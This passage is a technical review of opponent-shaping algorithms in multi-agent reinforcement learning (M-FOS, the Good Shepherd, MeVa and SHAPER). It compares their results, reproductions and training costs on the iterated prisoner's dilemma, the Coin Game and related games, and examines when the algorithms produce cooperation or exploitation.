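Lu and colleagues built two versions of M-FOS. The version for small games such as the prisoner's dilemma takes policies as input and outputs them directly. Its meta-policy, a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, maps the ten probabilities of the meta-state to a distribution over the five probabilities of the shaper's next policy. It needs no memory because the current meta-state contains everything relevant to the co-player's next update.

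This doesn't scale to games where the policies are neural networks. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) rebuilt M-FOS for the Coin Game with small networks, which still had 6,896 parameters in total. A meta-policy that read and wrote whole networks would have thousands of inputs and outputs, most of them with no clear meaning on their own.

The second version of M-FOS, which Lu and colleagues used for the Coin Game, has two recurrent networks, a meta-agent and an inner agent, each with a memory that it updates as it goes. After each episode, the meta-agent reads a record of the play and outputs a conditioning vector, a short list of numbers. The inner agent chooses moves based on this vector, which stays fixed throughout an episode, and its view of the board. Khan and colleagues explain that the inner agent's memory resets after every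 episode, while the meta-agent's carries over. The inner agent can therefore respond to a stolen coin a few moves later, while the meta-agent can respond to changes in the co-player's habits over several episodes. PPO trains both networks together to raise the total return.

The co-player learns from a batch of games played in parallel, so a meta-agent that followed only one of them would miss most of what the co-player had learned from. Khan and colleagues point out that the original M-FOS dealt with this by averaging over the batch, although Lu and colleagues didn't discuss it.

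The shaper has less control in the second version, because a conditioning vector can only select among behaviours that the inner network has learned to produce, whereas in the first version the shaper can select any memory-one policy. It also has less information, because a record of play reveals less than the policy behind it. If both players cooperated throughout the last episode of a prisoner's dilemma, the shaper can't tell whether its co-player was playing tit-for-tat or would have cooperated whatever happened. The shaper would have to defect to find out, and that would affect what the co-player learns next.

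Fung and colleagues analyse meta-states made up of either all the agents' policy parameters or past play. They allow past play only where it represents the policies well enough.

The record can also be much shorter than a full list of moves. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used a language model as the shaper and gave it the last pair of moves and a count of how often each outcome had occurred so far. The co-player updated after every 20-round episode, and the shaper updated after every five episodes. The shaper needed no conditioning vector because a single model took the counts as input and produced the moves.

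### The Good Shepherd

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, developed a simpler method at about the same time. They call the shaper a mechanism and its co-players participants, because they had institutions in mind, such as a tax system whose rules affect how people learn to behave. The mechanism keeps one policy while the participants learn, and it changes that policy only after the participants have finished. Its goal is to maximise

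E[ V₁(θ₁, θ₂(0)) + V₁(θ₁, θ₂(1)) + … + V₁(θ₁, θ₂(T)) ].

The sum resembles the one for M-FOS, but θ₁ is the same in every term.

Balaguer and colleagues trained the mechanism in two ways. The first differentiates through the participants' entire course of learning, as M-MAML does. The second uses evolution strategies, which need no derivatives. It adds random noise to the mechanism's parameters to create 256 variants, lets a new participant learn against each one, and moves the parameters towards the variants that earned the most. With 50 learning steps per participant and 10,000 updates of the mechanism, this required evaluating 128 million pairs of policies. Each evaluation took little compute because the games had exact formulas.

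Balaguer and colleagues tested both versions on 12 two-player, two-action games. Both matched the best alternative strategy in every game except the prisoner's dilemma, where they clearly beat it. Balaguer and colleagues also used the first method to train a mechanism that divides up a shared fund. Four participants each decided how much to contribute, the fund grew by 60%, and the mechanism, trained to maximise their total earnings, paid it back out. It did better than four simpler rules, such as equal shares, both with artificial learners and in an experiment with 236 groups of people. The results with people are less certain because many participants dropped out and Balaguer and colleagues had to remove 39% of the responses.

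In the ten-step example, a fixed policy can beat any sequence of tit-for-tat and defection. Under one such policy, an extreme form of extortion, the shaper cooperates with probability 0.51 after the learner cooperates and never after it defects. The learner averages −2 + 0.02p, so it still gains slightly by raising p, while the shaper averages −2 + 1.49p and gets −10.5 over the ten steps. This result relies on a learner that changes p by 0.1 however little it gains, since one that followed its gradient would hardly change p. A shaper that can switch policies does better still, earning −9.6 from eight steps of the extortionate policy followed by two of defection.

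In some games, a fixed policy can't shape the co-player. In matching pennies, one player wins a point if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they choose different sides. A co-player can learn to beat any fixed, predictable policy. Khan and colleagues found that the Good Shepherd averaged 0.0 per round against a naive learner in this game, while M-FOS, which can change its policy as the co-player learns, averaged 0.8.

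The Good Shepherd resembles the Stackelberg game, an older idea in economics in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then plays its best response. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022) explain in *Oracles & Followers* that The Good Shepherd doesn't necessarily find the leader's best commitment, because it also counts the rewards earned while the participants are still learning. They add that a Stackelberg leader wants a strategy that holds up however much the others learn, whereas a shaper tries to predict and exploit the way they learn.

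Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, showed when a changing plan can beat the best fixed commitment in the long run. They studied no-regret learners, which over time do about as well as the best single action would have done. Under mild conditions, a player who knows it faces such a learner can earn close to the Stackelberg value, which is the payoff from the best fixed commitment. Many common no-regret learners also favour whichever action would have earned the most in total so far. This makes them slow to respond when the other player changes strategy, and in some games that player can keep exploiting the delay to average more than the Stackelberg value per round.

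Deng and colleagues also proved that this is impossible if one player's gain is always the other's loss, or if the learner has only two actions. The learner in the ten-step example effectively has two actions, so the shaper could gain only temporarily if a no-regret learner took its place. The naive learner in matching pennies was not a no-regret learner, since it lost 0.8 per round when it could have broken even by choosing at random.

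Even a shaper that knows its co-player's learning rule exactly may be unable to find the best plan. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get close to the best plan against learners that favour the action with the highest total past payoff. This computational limit applies even when the shaper has nothing to learn from samples.

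## When training in the meta-game gives cooperation and when it gives exploitation

M-FOS trains the shaper to maximise only its own return, so the shaper learns to cooperate only if cooperating increases that return during training. Whether it does depends largely on the co-player. Lu and colleagues trained a separate meta-policy for each kind of co-player, so their results don't show a single agent exploiting weak co-players and cooperating with strong ones.

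### Results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Lu and colleagues ran each experiment 10 times, with 100 learning steps per meta-episode. The table shows the average payoffs per round, with M-FOS's payoff first. It includes results for both of Lu and colleagues' optimisers and for a later rerun in which Cooijmans and colleagues trained 30 models with the original code.

| Co-player | PPO | Genetic algorithm | Rerun by Cooijmans and colleagues |
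|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 | −0.56, −2.02 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 | −1.02, −1.02 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 | – |
| M-FOS | −1.01, −1.01 | – | −1.01, −1.01 |

With PPO, M-FOS earned about half a point more per round against a naive learner than it would have from mutual cooperation, while the learner earned less than −2. Any player can get at least −2 by always defecting, so a co-player that replied well to every policy would not have scored so low. The naive learner did because it takes a single gradient step against the policy M-FOS has just used, and M-FOS may use a different one in the next episode.

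Lu and colleagues removed this lag by training M-FOS against a co-player that sees the shaper's next policy and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply before playing. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. The possible payoffs against its policy lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they do under Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies. Their strategy with χ = 3 also earns −0.71 from a player who always cooperates. According to Lu and colleagues, M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover this kind of extortion. A shaper can get at most −0.5 from a co-player that never accepts less than −2, which requires the co-player to cooperate in every round and the shaper in half of them.

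Other groups have reproduced the exploitation of naive learners. Lee and colleagues got about −0.48 for M-FOS and −2.17 for the learner in two runs. Khan and colleagues had the agents play actual rounds instead of using the exact formula, and got −0.6 and −2.3. In the language-model experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, the shaper's co-player averaged 0.1 per round, where mutual defection gives each player 1.

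One feature of M-FOS that might explain these results is that it can switch to any policy after each episode. Cooijmans and colleagues argue that M-FOS therefore learns to act rather than to learn, and that it uses arbitrarily fast changes of policy to derail its co-players. Their own method, MeVa, changes its policy only by gradient steps on an estimate of its long-run return, yet it earned −0.55 against a naive learner, which got −2.00. So exploitation doesn't require sudden changes of policy, although they may explain how M-FOS pushes the learner below −2.

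M-FOS also takes its co-player's exact policy as input. This gives it no advantage over the naive learner, which uses both exact policies to compute its gradient, but M-FOS might still depend on it. Lee and colleagues built a version that instead uses the moves from the previous 20-round match. On a scale where mutual cooperation scores 3 and mutual defection scores 1, this version averaged 3.13 against a naive learner, which averaged 1.83. The version that uses the exact policy averaged 3.88, and the learner averaged 1.08.

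### Whether M-FOS exploits LOLA

Lu and colleagues' headline result against LOLA, a score of −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, comes from the genetic algorithm. With PPO, the two agents almost fully cooperated. The main results give only the better of the two optimisers for each pairing, and the appendix shows them separately. When Cooijmans and colleagues reran the experiment, their result matched the PPO one.

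Reporting the better result is a reasonable way to show that LOLA can be exploited, since one successful meta-policy is enough, but it is misleading about what a typical training run will produce. Lu and colleagues also state that M-FOS beats the payoff of mutual cooperation against every algorithm except itself. The genetic algorithm's results are enough to support this claim, but PPO's are not.

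M-FOS can also cooperate because its optimiser fails to find a more profitable plan. When trained with PPO, M-FOS scored −1.03 against LOLA's −1.02, although a better meta-policy would have earned it −0.73, so cooperation was not its best reply. PPO probably missed the better plan because LOLA tends towards tit-for-tat, which makes cooperation easy to find by small improvements, whereas the genetic algorithm tries much larger changes.

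### Matching pennies, Chicken and Stag Hunt

In matching pennies, M-FOS won 0.20 points per round from a naive learner, 0.19 from LOLA and 0.22 from M-MAML. Extortion is impossible in a zero-sum game, so these gains must come from the co-player's delay in adapting. M-FOS moves the naive learner's policy in a cycle and stays one step ahead of it. LOLA looks only one update ahead and gradually settles at the equilibrium, where it wins almost nothing.

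Cooijmans and colleagues found an error in the comparison with M-MAML. Lu and colleagues had trained M-MAML's starting policy as player 1 but used it as player 2. This works in a symmetric game such as the prisoner's dilemma, but in matching pennies a starting policy that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. M-MAML's scores in matching pennies are therefore meaningless. The error doesn't affect the results against naive learners and LOLA, which Cooijmans and colleagues reproduced.

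Lee and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy in the same game. With the learning rate printed in the paper, M-FOS won 0.13 per round from a naive learner, but with the ten times higher rate in the authors' code, it won 0.19.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −100. M-FOS averaged 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, against a naive learner, which averaged −1.03.

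LOLA did better than M-FOS in this game, with 0.87 to −0.94. After its first update, LOLA usually goes straight, and M-FOS by default starts from a random policy and can't choose its first move. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its starting policy as well, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. The advantage in Chicken therefore goes to whichever player commits first, and a shaper that plans 100 steps ahead can still lose it. (Any round without a crash adds up to zero, so a combined score of −1 means that the players crashed in about one round in 200.)

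Two LOLA agents did far worse together. Lu and colleagues report a score of −85.96, meaning the agents crashed in about 86% of rounds. Cooijmans and colleagues report −1.64, but with a learning step 25 times smaller, so how badly the agents do probably depends on the step size.

M-FOS can also cooperate with a naive learner when it has nothing to gain by exploiting one. In the version of Stag Hunt that Lee and colleagues used, each player gets 4 points per round if both hunt a stag. A player who hunts a hare while the other hunts a stag gets 3 and leaves the other with 0, so M-FOS would have earned one point less per round by exploiting the learner. M-FOS averaged 3.93 with a naive learner, which averaged 3.95.

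### The Coin Game

In Lu and colleagues' Coin Game experiments, each inner episode had 16 moves and each meta-episode had 16 learning steps. The naive learner used PPO. The scores below are totals for a whole meta-episode.

| Pair | First player | Second player | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and PPO | 44.26 | −24.62 | 19.64 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 20.56 | 20.56 | 41.12 |
| PPO and PPO | 4.25 | 4.25 | 8.50 |

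The returns in the first of these results show exploitation, though some later accounts present it as cooperation. The PPO agent loses 2 points for each coin M-FOS steals, so to end at −24.62 it must have lost more than 12 coins per meta-episode, even if it picked up none itself. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author also worked on M-FOS, nevertheless describes M-FOS as guiding the PPO agent "toward socially optimal cooperation".

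The description has some basis, since the combined score was higher than for two PPO agents. Lu and colleagues also plotted the probability that the PPO agent picks up coins of its own colour, which rose over the meta-episode. The PPO agent seems to have learned to leave M-FOS's coins alone while M-FOS kept taking some of the PPO agent's. But the plot isn't conclusive, because if M-FOS reaches its own coins first, most of the coins left will be the PPO agent's colour anyway.

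Khan and colleagues found a related problem with the Coin Game. Late in training, an experienced shaper plays against co-players that have just started to learn. It can hold them back by picking up every coin first, without influencing which coins they try to pick up. A high score is therefore partly evidence of skill at the game, as well as shaping. Khan and colleagues recommend checking that new co-players can still learn against an ordinary trained agent. They also call the original M-FOS results in this game very preliminary, and later work tried M-FOS on larger boards.

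Reruns on the small board have given very different results. With the original code, Lee and colleagues got about 71 for M-FOS and −75 for the naive learner. The combined score of −4 is slightly worse than the zero expected from two players who pick up every coin they can. Khan and colleagues trained M-FOS with evolution strategies and got 3.13 per episode for M-FOS and 2.27 for the naive learner, which looks much more like cooperation. But the Good Shepherd earned 5.44 in the same test while its co-player got −4.17. As with PPO against LOLA, M-FOS probably cooperated because its optimiser failed to find a way to exploit the co-player for a higher score.

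### Why two shapers can cooperate

Extortion works only if the other player gives in. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma use an extortionate strategy with the same factor χ, greater than 1. One strategy enforces s_X + 2 = χ(s_Y + 2) and the other enforces s_Y + 2 = χ(s_X + 2). Substituting the second into the first gives

s_X + 2 = χ²(s_X + 2),

which is possible only if s_X = −2. Both players then get the payoff of mutual defection.

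A naive learner gives in because it follows its gradient, which depends on the shaper's policy. It may defect after the shaper has exploited it, but it starts cooperating again as soon as the gradient favours cooperation, however badly the shaper has treated it. The shaper can therefore easily restore cooperation and exploit the learner again.

Another shaper can make exploitation unprofitable, because it chooses its next policy after seeing the last pair of policies. Suppose one shaper always cooperates and the other defects for a whole episode. The exploiter gains 1 point per round compared with mutual cooperation. If the first shaper then responds with constant defection, the exploiter loses 1 point per round in each later episode, and two such episodes more than cancel the gain. Exploitation fails even sooner against tit-for-tat, because a shaper that always defects gets 0 in the first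 round and −2 in every later one. Its average is −1.92 at γ = 0.96, compared with −1 for mutual cooperation.

Two M-FOS agents trained together in the prisoner's dilemma scored −1.01, and Lu and colleagues found that most of their final policies were close to tit-for-tat. Each agent had learned from experience which meta-policies earn high rewards. Later research has analysed cooperation between learning-aware agents in more detail.

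Cooperation isn't the only stable result. If one shaper always defects, the other's best reply is to defect too. If one always extorts, the other does best by giving in. The objective is the same in all these cases, so training must determine which outcome the shapers reach.

Chicken may show the one-sided outcome. In the rerun by Cooijmans and colleagues, M-FOS averaged −0.01 in self-play, with a standard error of 0.13 across 30 models, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7. Mutual swerving would give a similar average, but with scores this spread out, one shaper probably went straight while the other gave way in many runs, and their scores cancelled out. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard error rounded to zero.

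Changing the reward can produce cooperation even with weaker learners. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that when M-FOS maximised the average return of both players, it led every co-player tested to full mutual cooperation. M-FOS stopped exploiting these co-players only with this shared reward.

### How much the cooperation depends on the training schedule

Two shapers that train together from scratch are naive learners in the meta-game, since each treats the other's meta-policy as part of the environment. The result can therefore depend heavily on their initialization, as it does for naive learners in the inner game. To address this, Lu and colleagues train each M-FOS agent against a naive learner with probability λ, and otherwise train the two M-FOS agents against each other (meta-self-play). λ starts at 1 and falls gradually to 0.

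This schedule borrows from two ideas in game theory. Cognitive hierarchy models rank players by how many steps of reasoning they take about each other. The tracing procedure chooses among equilibria by giving all players the same initial belief about how others will behave and letting them adjust. In M-FOS, the naive learner takes the place of that shared belief.

Lu and colleagues described the schedule only in general terms, but Lee and colleagues got the numbers from the code. In the prisoner's dilemma, λ falls by 0.0015 per update and reaches 0 after 667 of the 1,024 updates. In the Coin Game, it falls by 0.005 per update and reaches 0 after 200 of 1,000. Each update in the prisoner's dilemma uses 409,600 pairs of policies, so all 1,024 updates use about 420 million pairs.

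The schedule may work because the shaper must learn to reward cooperation before it can exploit a naive learner. When two shapers start to meet regularly, each already has a meta-policy that responds to the other's behaviour, so cooperation can be rewarded from the start. This rarely happens between two random policies.

Lee and colleagues tested M-FOS without the self-play part of its training by training it only on naive learners and then pairing it with a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, this version scored 0.005 on a scale where the worst method in their self-play comparison scores 0 and the best scores 1. M-FOS trained with the full schedule scored 1.028, slightly above the best of the other methods, and averaged 2.988 per round out of a possible 3. Training on naive learners alone had produced an exploiter that did badly against other exploiters. It also did badly with LOLA,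 averaging 1.66 per round to LOLA's 1.53. In Stag Hunt, where there was little to gain from exploitation, the version trained only on naive learners scored 0.970 with its copy.

M-FOS agents that have trained only against naive learners don't cooperate fully when they meet, even though they use the same algorithm and objective. This limits the Cooperative AI Foundation's conclusion from the original experiments that a world full of M-FOS agents would be as cooperative as possible. The conclusion may still hold for agents that have trained against each other.

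Khan and colleagues found an exception in a version of the prisoner's dilemma played on a grid, where the objects a player has collected determine how likely it is to cooperate. M-FOS had trained only on naive learners, yet it averaged 16.25 with a copy of itself, compared with 5.56 for a pair of naive learners. With a different shaper that had trained in the same way, it averaged only 5.08. Cooperation can therefore arise without the schedule, but in this case it didn't extend to an unfamiliar partner. M-FOS had also been less exploitative of naive learners in this game, earning 15.49 per episode against one that earned 23.88.

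Lu and colleagues didn't report the opposite test, which would train two M-FOS agents purely in self-play from the first update. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with a version of DUOS that trained only against itself, and it reached full cooperation within about 10 matches. However, both copies shared a single learned rule, and training maximised the average of their returns. This removes the conflict of interest that the M-FOS schedule has to overcome, so we can't tell from this result whether two selfish shapers would learn to cooperate without the schedule.

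Even with the schedule, cooperation is less reliable in the Coin Game than in the prisoner's dilemma. Lee and colleagues ran the original code three times and decided in advance that at least two runs had to score 15.4 or more in self-play. The scores were 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42, so the test failed. On a slightly different version of the game, two pairs scored 29.95 and 25.98, while the third scored −3.48. In all these tests, the two shapers had trained together, so the results don't show whether M-FOS agents from separate training runs would cooperate when they first met.

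## Attempts to make the meta-game cheaper to learn, 2023

Training M-FOS takes about 420 million pairs of policies in the prisoner's dilemma and requires two networks with separate memories in the Coin Game. In 2023, researchers looked for less demanding ways to learn in the same meta-game. Cooijmans and colleagues trained a network to predict how well a pair of policies will do in the long run, and Khan and colleagues merged the two networks of M-FOS into one. In *Leading the Pack* (2023), Souly, Willi and colleagues then tested the merged network in games with up to five players.

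### Meta-Value Learning

Let x stand for both players' current policies and f(x) for the shaper's return when they play each other. The meta-value of x is this return plus the discounted returns after all later learning steps:

V(x) = f(x) + γf(x′) + γ²f(x″) + … = f(x) + γV(x′).

Here x′ is the pair of policies after both players' next update, and γ is the discount factor between learning steps. Meta-Value Learning (MeVa) changes the shaper's own policy, x₁, in the direction that raises the meta-value:

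x₁ ← x₁ + α · ∂V(x)/∂x₁.

At γ = 0, V(x) equals f(x) and the shaper is a naive learner. With a higher γ, it also considers where the two policies are heading. If both players use MeVa, x′ comes from the same rule for both, so neither makes LOLA's mistake of treating the other as a naive learner. Against other kinds of learners, the shaper only has to observe how their policies change.

The update is also the best small change the shaper can make. A change Δ raises the meta-value by about Δ · ∂V/∂x₁. With a penalty of |Δ|²/(2α) to discourage large changes, the best choice is Δ = α · ∂V/∂x₁, which is the update above. The linear approximation is accurate only if the co-player also moves in small steps.

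MeVa estimates V(x) by training a network, V̂, to make V̂(x) match f(x) + γV̂(x′). This technique, called bootstrapping in reinforcement learning, needs only one learning step because the network's estimate replaces all the later returns. Without bootstrapping, the shaper could estimate V(x) by simulating a long run of learning and adding up the returns.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the players pass through pairs of policies with returns of −2, −1.5 and then −1 forever. The third pair has a meta-value of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Once the network predicts this value, one learning step is enough to estimate the second pair's meta-value as −1.5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10.5, and one more gives −11.45 for the first. The network can reuse its estimate for the third pair when evaluating any other pair that leads to it. Bootstrapping can also reduce variance, since it replaces a sum of many noisy returns with a single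 noisy return and a prediction. But it also introduces bias, because the prediction may be wrong, especially early in training.

In a prisoner's dilemma experiment, Cooijmans and colleagues found that a network trained on single learning steps seemed to learn only short-term effects, so their standard version simulates ten steps at a time. At γ = 0.95, the value they used in their tests, the returns from ten steps make up 40% of the total weight, so the network's estimates still supply at least 60%.

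The gradient of an untrained value network is meaningless, so in the matrix games the shaper follows the ordinary gradient of f(x) and uses the network only to estimate the returns after the next update. Without this change, training was hard to get started. The network also trains on many discount factors at once. When γ was fixed at 0.95 instead, the players ended in mutual defection.

Based on the published settings for MeVa and M-FOS, training MeVa in a matrix game takes roughly 27 million pairs of policies and five minutes on one GPU. M-FOS takes about sixteen times as many pairs. Both methods computed the return with an exact formula, so the difference is not a saving in samples. MeVa also used exact gradients of that return. In a game without a formula, it would have to estimate the gradients from play, which would bring back some of the variance.

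### MeVa's results and its limit

The Logistic Game is small enough to show where every starting point leads. Each player's policy is a single number, and player 1's return is

f₁ = 4σ(x₁)(2σ(x₂) − 1) − a small penalty for large numbers,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) lies between 0 and 1. Player 2's return is the mirror image. Apart from the penalty, a player gains by raising its number if the other's is positive and by lowering it if the other's is negative. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one with both numbers near −5, where each player gets about −0.1, and one with both near 5, where each gets about 3.9.

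Naive learners end up at whichever outcome is nearer to their starting point. LOLA reaches the better one from slightly more starting points. COLA reaches it from many more, but overshoots it when the look-ahead rate is high. With a discount factor γ above 0.9, MeVa reached the better outcome from every starting point that Cooijmans and colleagues surveyed. The discount factor matters because returns fall at first on the way to the better outcome. If both players raise their numbers together from −5, each one's return drops to about −0.5 before it rises, so a short-sighted learner turns back.

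In the matrix games, Cooijmans and colleagues trained ten models for each kind of co-player. The table shows the average payoffs per round, with MeVa's first.

| Co-player | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.55, −2.00 | 0.24, −0.24 | 0.96, −0.98 |
| LOLA | −1.15, −1.03 | 0.30, −0.30 | −0.23, 0.14 |
| M-MAML | −0.53, −1.99 | 0.01, −0.01 | 0.17, −0.91 |
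| MeVa | −1.05, −1.05 | 0.00, 0.00 | −0.08, −0.08 |

In matching pennies, MeVa wins more than M-FOS does from both naive learners and LOLA. LOLA does slightly better than MeVa in the prisoner's dilemma and also does better in Chicken. Cooijmans and colleagues didn't play MeVa against M-FOS because they saw no fair way to train the two together.

All these policies have at most five parameters. With neural network policies, MeVa would have the same difficulty as the version of M-FOS that takes whole policies as input, which Cooijmans and colleagues call a major challenge. Part of the problem is that many sets of weights produce the same policy, as *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) explains. For example, the units in a hidden layer of 16 can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders without changing what the network does. A value network that takes the weights as input has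 to learn to give all of these arrangements the same value.

Cooijmans and colleagues hoped to solve this with fingerprinting, a technique from *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020). It runs each policy on a small set of test situations and gives the value network the resulting actions instead of the weights. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) describes how training can also select the test situations. Fingerprinting could also remove MeVa's need to see the co-player's parameters during and after training.

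Bootstrapping shortens the learning runs that the shaper has to simulate. But the shaper still has to learn the value of every pair of policies it might meet, which is much harder when the policies are larger.

### SHAPER: one network and one memory

Khan and colleagues' method, SHAPER, is a single recurrent network that takes observations of the game as input, not policies. It chooses each move and updates its memory as it plays. The memory carries over between inner episodes and resets only at the end of a meta-episode, when a new co-player arrives. As with M-FOS, the network's parameters stay fixed during a meta-episode, so anything it learns about a particular co-player must be stored in its memory.

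Khan and colleagues distinguish between history, the events of the current inner episode, and context, the events of the whole meta-episode. In M-FOS, the inner agent receives context only through the fixed conditioning vector. SHAPER can use both history and context for every move.

SHAPER is a special case of M-FOS in which the moves of the inner game are the only actions. Khan and colleagues think that M-FOS can represent equally good strategies, but that its more complicated structure makes them harder to find. SHAPER has 1,104 parameters in the matrix games, compared with 5,360 for M-FOS. The counts are 2,272 and 6,896 in the Coin Game, and 21,896 and 29,024 in the largest games, so the relative difference shrinks as the games grow. SHAPER's design was also the starting point for ShapeLLM, the language-model shaper that Garcia Segura and colleagues tested.

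Like M-FOS, SHAPER averages over the batch of games its co-player learns from. Suppose the co-player plays 100 games in parallel, and the shaper defects in 90 of them and cooperates in 10. The co-player's next update reflects mostly the defections, but a copy of the shaper that remembers only one of the other 10 games would expect the co-player to become more cooperative. SHAPER corrects for this by mixing the memories of its copies:

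h ← w · (average of h over all parallel games) + (1 − w) · h,

where h is the memory in one game and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The second term keeps some information about the particular game. When Khan and colleagues tested the technique, it made M-FOS learn faster in the prisoner's dilemma. It made no significant difference to M-FOS in matching pennies, or to SHAPER in either game, perhaps because SHAPER's longer memory already contained enough information about the co-player's learning.

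### Training budgets and scores

In the matrix games, Khan and colleagues used 100 rounds per inner episode and 100 inner episodes per meta-episode. They also used the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma and a similar version of matching pennies, both adapted from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent tests. Players on an 8×8 board see only part of their surroundings and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. They play a round whenever one player hits the other with a beam.

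They trained SHAPER with evolution strategies. For the prisoner's dilemma, the paper lists 5,000 generations of 1,000 candidate networks, which comes to at least 500 million inner episodes and 50 billion rounds. Lee and colleagues found only 1,000 generations in the paper's configuration files, so the true figure may be a fifth of that. The grid games used 1,000 generations of 1,000 candidates, with 500 inner episodes of 128 moves each, which also comes to at least 500 million inner episodes. Training took about five days on eight GPUs, about as long as for M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, so the smaller network didn't make training noticeably faster.

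The table shows results against naive learners, with the shaper's payoff first. All three methods used evolution strategies. The first two rows give averages per round, and the others give totals per inner episode.

| Game | SHAPER | M-FOS | Good Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.1, −2.8 | −0.6, −2.3 | −1.0, −1.3 |
| Matching pennies | 0.9, −0.9 | 0.8, −0.8 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Coin Game | 4.63, −3.35 | 3.13, 2.27 | 5.44, −4.17 |
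| Grid prisoner's dilemma | 22.44, 21.49 | 15.49, 23.88 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| Grid matching pennies | 0.14, −0.14 | 0.11, −0.11 | 0.00, 0.00 |

SHAPER scored higher than M-FOS in every game, although the difference in grid matching pennies was smaller than the variation between runs. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, its scores are consistent with SHAPER defecting in about nine out of ten rounds while the co-player cooperates in almost every round. In the Coin Game, SHAPER's higher score came at the co-player's expense, and the combined score was much lower than with M-FOS. In the grid prisoner's dilemma, the combined score was about 12% higher, and the two players shared it almost equally.

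SHAPER influenced its co-player in that game by controlling which coins were available. In the first 20 episodes, it picked up almost all the coins, especially the defect coins. This left the co-player with cooperate coins, and it earned some reward while holding them and learned to prefer them. By the end, cooperate coins made up about 40% of SHAPER's collection and 60% of the co-player's, compared with about 10% for a pair of naive learners.

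The choice of optimiser mattered at least as much as merging the networks. When Khan and colleagues trained M-FOS with PPO in the grid prisoner's dilemma, it earned only 7.42, less than half as much as with evolution strategies. PPO explores by randomising individual moves, while evolution strategies make one random change to the parameters and keep it for the whole meta-episode. Keeping one change probably adds less noise over a long meta-episode, and in this game a meta-episode lasts 64,000 moves.

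### What the memory contributes

The Coin Game can't show whether memory helps. The Good Shepherd had no memory and still earned the most, because the board often reveals what the players have just done. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, one player has almost certainly just taken the other's coin.

Khan and colleagues therefore tested memory in the matrix games. In one test, a co-player in the prisoner's dilemma stopped learning after two episodes. The best plan from then on was to stop shaping it and exploit its fixed policy. SHAPER detected the change and averaged −0.8 per round. An agent without context, apparently the Good Shepherd, kept playing as before and averaged −1.25.

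In another test, they reset SHAPER's memory after every episode of matching pennies. (The table of results labels this version "without history", but the reset removes context.) With two rounds per episode, the reset lowered SHAPER's winnings from 0.5 to 0.0 per round. With 100 rounds per episode, SHAPER won 0.5 per round with or without the reset, because it could work out the co-player's current policy during the episode. This suggests that memory across episodes is most valuable when each episode reveals little about the co-player's policy.

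In Lee and colleagues' 2026 tournaments, SHAPER averaged 0.713 on a scale from 0 to 1. It ranked second of the four methods that had played all five games, behind DUOS at 0.815 and ahead of M-FOS at 0.614, though the confidence intervals for SHAPER and M-FOS overlap slightly. Against copies of itself, SHAPER averaged 0.332, the lowest of the five methods ranked on that test. It had trained only against naive learners, and when it played M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma, each scored about 1.4, compared with the 3 each would have scored through mutual cooperation.

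They also found that SHAPER's policy depends on the length of the games it trains on. A model trained on 100 episodes of 100 rounds scored 3.63 against a naive learner in that format, but only 2.67 over 50 episodes of 20 rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained three new models in the shorter format and set a threshold of 3.15, which would recover half of the difference. The three runs averaged 2.97, and only one reached the threshold. SHAPER has a smaller network and simpler memory, but it still needs hundreds of millions of episodes and may need retraining when the format changes.

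### More than two players

Souly and colleagues extended SHAPER to groups of three to five players. The network needs no separate model of each co-player, so they could keep its memory at 16 units for every group size. Each meta-episode had 1,000 inner episodes of 100 rounds each, ten times as many episodes as Khan and colleagues used in the two-player matrix games. All the naive learners updated after every inner episode.

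They used four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 extra point, and each co-player who cooperates adds 2. In Snowdrift, someone has to clear a road, and those who help share the work. In the tragedy of the commons, everyone gets 5 points if enough players give up 3 points each. In Stag Hunt, a successful hunt needs a minimum number of hunters, who give up points to hunt but share the catch with everyone.

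Total welfare was usually higher when one SHAPER agent played with naive learners than when one LOLA agent did. SHAPER exploited its co-players in all three-player games but had mixed success in larger groups. As the number of players grew, the advantage of both methods over naive learning shrank, and in the largest groups they often failed to find better outcomes than naive learners. Stag Hunt and the tragedy of the commons were especially difficult because cooperation benefits players only when enough of them cooperate.

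In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper has less influence in a larger group because it makes one move per round, so it can't reward one co-player and punish another at the same time. Suppose it cooperates only if every co-player cooperated in the previous round, and nobody else reacts to earlier moves. A co-player's choice then affects the shaper's next move only when all the other co-players cooperate. If each of them does so with probability q, cooperating raises the shaper's probability of cooperating in the next round by q with three players, q² with four and q³ with five. At γ = 0.96, a co-player gains from cooperating only if this increase exceeds 0.52, so q must be above 0.52 with three players, 0.72 with four and 0.80 with five.

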